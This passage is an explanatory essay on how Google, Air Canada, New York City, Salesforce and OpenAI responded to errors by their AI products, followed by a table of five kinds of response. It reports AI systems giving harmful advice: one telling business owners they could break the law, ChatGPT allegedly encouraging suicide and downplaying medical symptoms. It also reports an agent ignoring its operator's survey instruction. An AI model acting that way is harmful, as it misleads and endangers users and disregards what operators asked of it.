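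Google kept the feature but restricted it for some searches. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes at the end of the month. The software would rely less on satire and forum posts, try to detect nonsensical questions, and show fewer summaries for types of search where they hadn't helped. Google also tightened the conditions for showing summaries in health searches.

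In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported more misleading health summaries from Google, including some on the normal results of liver blood tests. Google removed the summaries for some of those searches, but the newspaper found that slightly rewording the searches could still produce them. Blocking particular questions is therefore an unreliable way to limit the scope of a product that accepts free text.

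Later tests of accuracy had mixed results. AI Overviews performed about as well as specialised medical tools in the NYU study, but AI search summaries did worse than chatbots in NPR's propaganda test. Neither test measured the error rate for ordinary searches, and both are consistent with the feature having improved greatly since it told people to put glue on pizza and eat rocks.

Users have little power to punish Google for such errors. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can stop opening it, but AI Overviews appear above the search results she came for. If she ignores the summary and clicks a link, she is still using Google.

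In February 2023, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day after an advertisement for Bard, Google's first rival to ChatGPT, contained a false claim about a space telescope. Investors may have worried less about the error than about Google falling behind, because Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its own search engine. Google went on to release more AI products, which suggests it didn't believe that investors mainly wanted fewer mistakes.

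### Two narrow bots that gave wrong advice

Even a support bot that deals with only one company's rules can get them wrong. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the bot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

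In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer named Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told him, but the tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. By the time newspapers reported the ruling, the chatbot seemed to have disappeared from the site.

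The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal received no evidence about how the bot worked, so it may not have used a large language model. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning about responsibility applies easily to newer bots because it didn't depend on the technology.

Single claims of this size are unlikely to change an airline's plans. Suppose a bot is wrong in 5% of conversations, and one in 100 of the customers it misleads wins C$812. The expected cost is

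0.05 × 0.01 × C$812 ≈ C$0.41 per conversation

If a human agent would cost C$5 more per conversation, the airline still saves money by keeping the bot unless more than about one in eight misled customers win a claim. Most will never go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, and some won't discover that the bot was wrong. Embarrassing headlines may have mattered more to Air Canada than the award.

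New York City did not risk losing customers to a competitor when its chatbot made errors. The city launched it in October 2023 to give business owners reliable information from official web pages. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found it advising them to break the law. For example, it said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Then-mayor Eric Adams kept it online, and the city strengthened the chatbot's warnings. In January 2026, his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down to save money.

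Both bots were narrow and had correct official information available, so a limited scope does not guarantee accuracy. New York's response also shows how weak the pressure to fix a bot can be. The city's bot could also harm workers and tenants who had never used it and had no way of knowing that their employer or landlord had.

### Fixed rules at Salesforce

Salesforce promised businesses agents that could handle customer requests largely on their own. The failures were less dramatic than Google's. Besides the service agent that recommended competitors' products, there was a customer-support agent at Vivint, a home-security company. Vivint had instructed it to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but it sometimes didn't, the technology publication The Information reported in December 2025. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with an ordinary program that sent the survey automatically.

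The Information described Salesforce executives who had lost some confidence in language models. The company denied that it was abandoning the technology, and its published guides suggest a smaller change, with fixed code reserved for sensitive steps and a language model handling the conversation. These rules limit what an agent can decide, but not how many subjects it can discuss. Salesforce also sells the tools for writing such rules, so it has a commercial reason to stress that models need them.

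The Salesforce case shows most clearly how customers can change a product without a scandal or a lawsuit. Vivint knew how many conversations its agent had held and how many surveys it had sent, so it could count the failures. As a paying customer, it could also ask Salesforce for a fix. A consumer who asks an assistant 20 questions about tax doesn't know how many answers were wrong and has no contract that lets her demand better ones.

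### The states' suits against OpenAI

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT's scope broad through four years of known errors, but it now faces larger legal claims than any company above. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued it in separate state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The attorneys general allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, violence and suicide, and that OpenAI falsely presented it as "trustworthy and reliable". Their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

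OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Florida had already sued in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Sam Altman personally as well as the company, and the state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that maximum, 25,000 violations would cost as much as Apple's Siri settlement. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, so the total could be enormous if a court counts each misled user as a separate violation, but it might instead count each misleading advertisement.

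Like the Siri case, these suits are partly about the gap between what a company said and what it delivered. OpenAI could close that gap by making ChatGPT more reliable or, at much lower cost, by describing it more modestly. A verdict based only on the words "trustworthy and reliable" might therefore change the advertising without reducing the error rate.

Legal claims based on the advice itself would put more pressure on companies to change their products. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a suit by a man who nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but in later conversations dropped that advice, played down his symptoms and suggested specific drugs. If a court held OpenAI liable despite the earlier warning, the company would have a reason to add stricter rules for medical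 questions or decline more of them. A ruling that the warning was enough would give it more reason to add a one-sentence warning to each reply instead.

### Five kinds of response

Companies responded to these failures in five ways, and several used more than one:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Withdrawing the product | Galactica's demo; apparently Air Canada's bot |
| Narrowing what it covers | Apple's six-month pause of news summaries; Google's limits on some health searches |
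| Adding rules | Salesforce's fixed steps; Siri AI's refusal to summarise links |
| Waiting | Apple's postponement of the new Siri |
| Keeping the scope while patching | ChatGPT; AI Overviews as a whole; New York's bot until 2026 |

Companies withdrew products that they could easily do without. Galactica was a free research demo, and Air Canada could sell flights without a chatbot. ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product and search is Google's, so withdrawing them would have cost those companies far more than the errors did.

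Companies narrowed their products when the errors fell into a category that software could separate from the rest and someone outside the company kept pointing to that category. Apple could reliably switch off summaries by type of app, while Google had to recognise health questions from their wording and missed some. Even Apple's restriction was temporary. None of the large consumer products in these cases became permanently much narrower after its errors became known, and Siri became much broader.

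These cases are weak support for the view that users, investors and courts will force companies to sell narrow products. The pressure was strong enough to change a setting, a category or a release date. It was strongest from people who could measure the failures, such as publishers and business customers. Ordinary users had less influence, perhaps because many never learned of the errors that affected them.

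Patching can also be the right response. If an assistant gives useful answers to 98% of requests and its worst errors are all in one category, removing that category helps users more than removing the product. But companies patch the errors that attract attention. Millions may see a pizza recipe with glue in it shared online, though few would follow such an absurd recipe. A slightly wrong range for a blood test can do far more damage, but it goes unnoticed until a doctor or a journalist checks it.

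### Failures and successes that nobody reports

These cases are not a fair sample of AI products, because journalists are more likely to discover faults in products that many people use. Suppose companies release 1,000 narrow bots, 50 of which have a serious fault, and 10 broad assistants, all of which have one. If journalists discover five of the faulty bots and all ten faulty assistants, newspapers will report twice as many failures in broad products as in narrow ones. Readers couldn't work out from these reports how often either kind gives a wrong answer without knowing how many requests each had handled.

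Outsiders are even less likely to hear about caution that works. A bank that limits its assistant to account balances and has no trouble for three years will not make the news, and neither will a company that drops an assistant after finding in tests that it fails a fifth of the time. Outsiders know about Apple's decision to wait only because the company had already advertised the features. Other companies may have waited just as long for the same reason, and if many did, the known cases make the industry look less careful than it is.

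The missing cases could also support the opposite conclusion. Some companies may have received complaints about wrong answers, settled them privately and changed nothing. Others may have narrowed a product after an error and lost so many customers that they closed it. To find out which response works best, researchers would need to list products at launch and record each one's error rates, customers and later changes, including whether it closed. Companies hold most of that information, and few have a reason to publish it.
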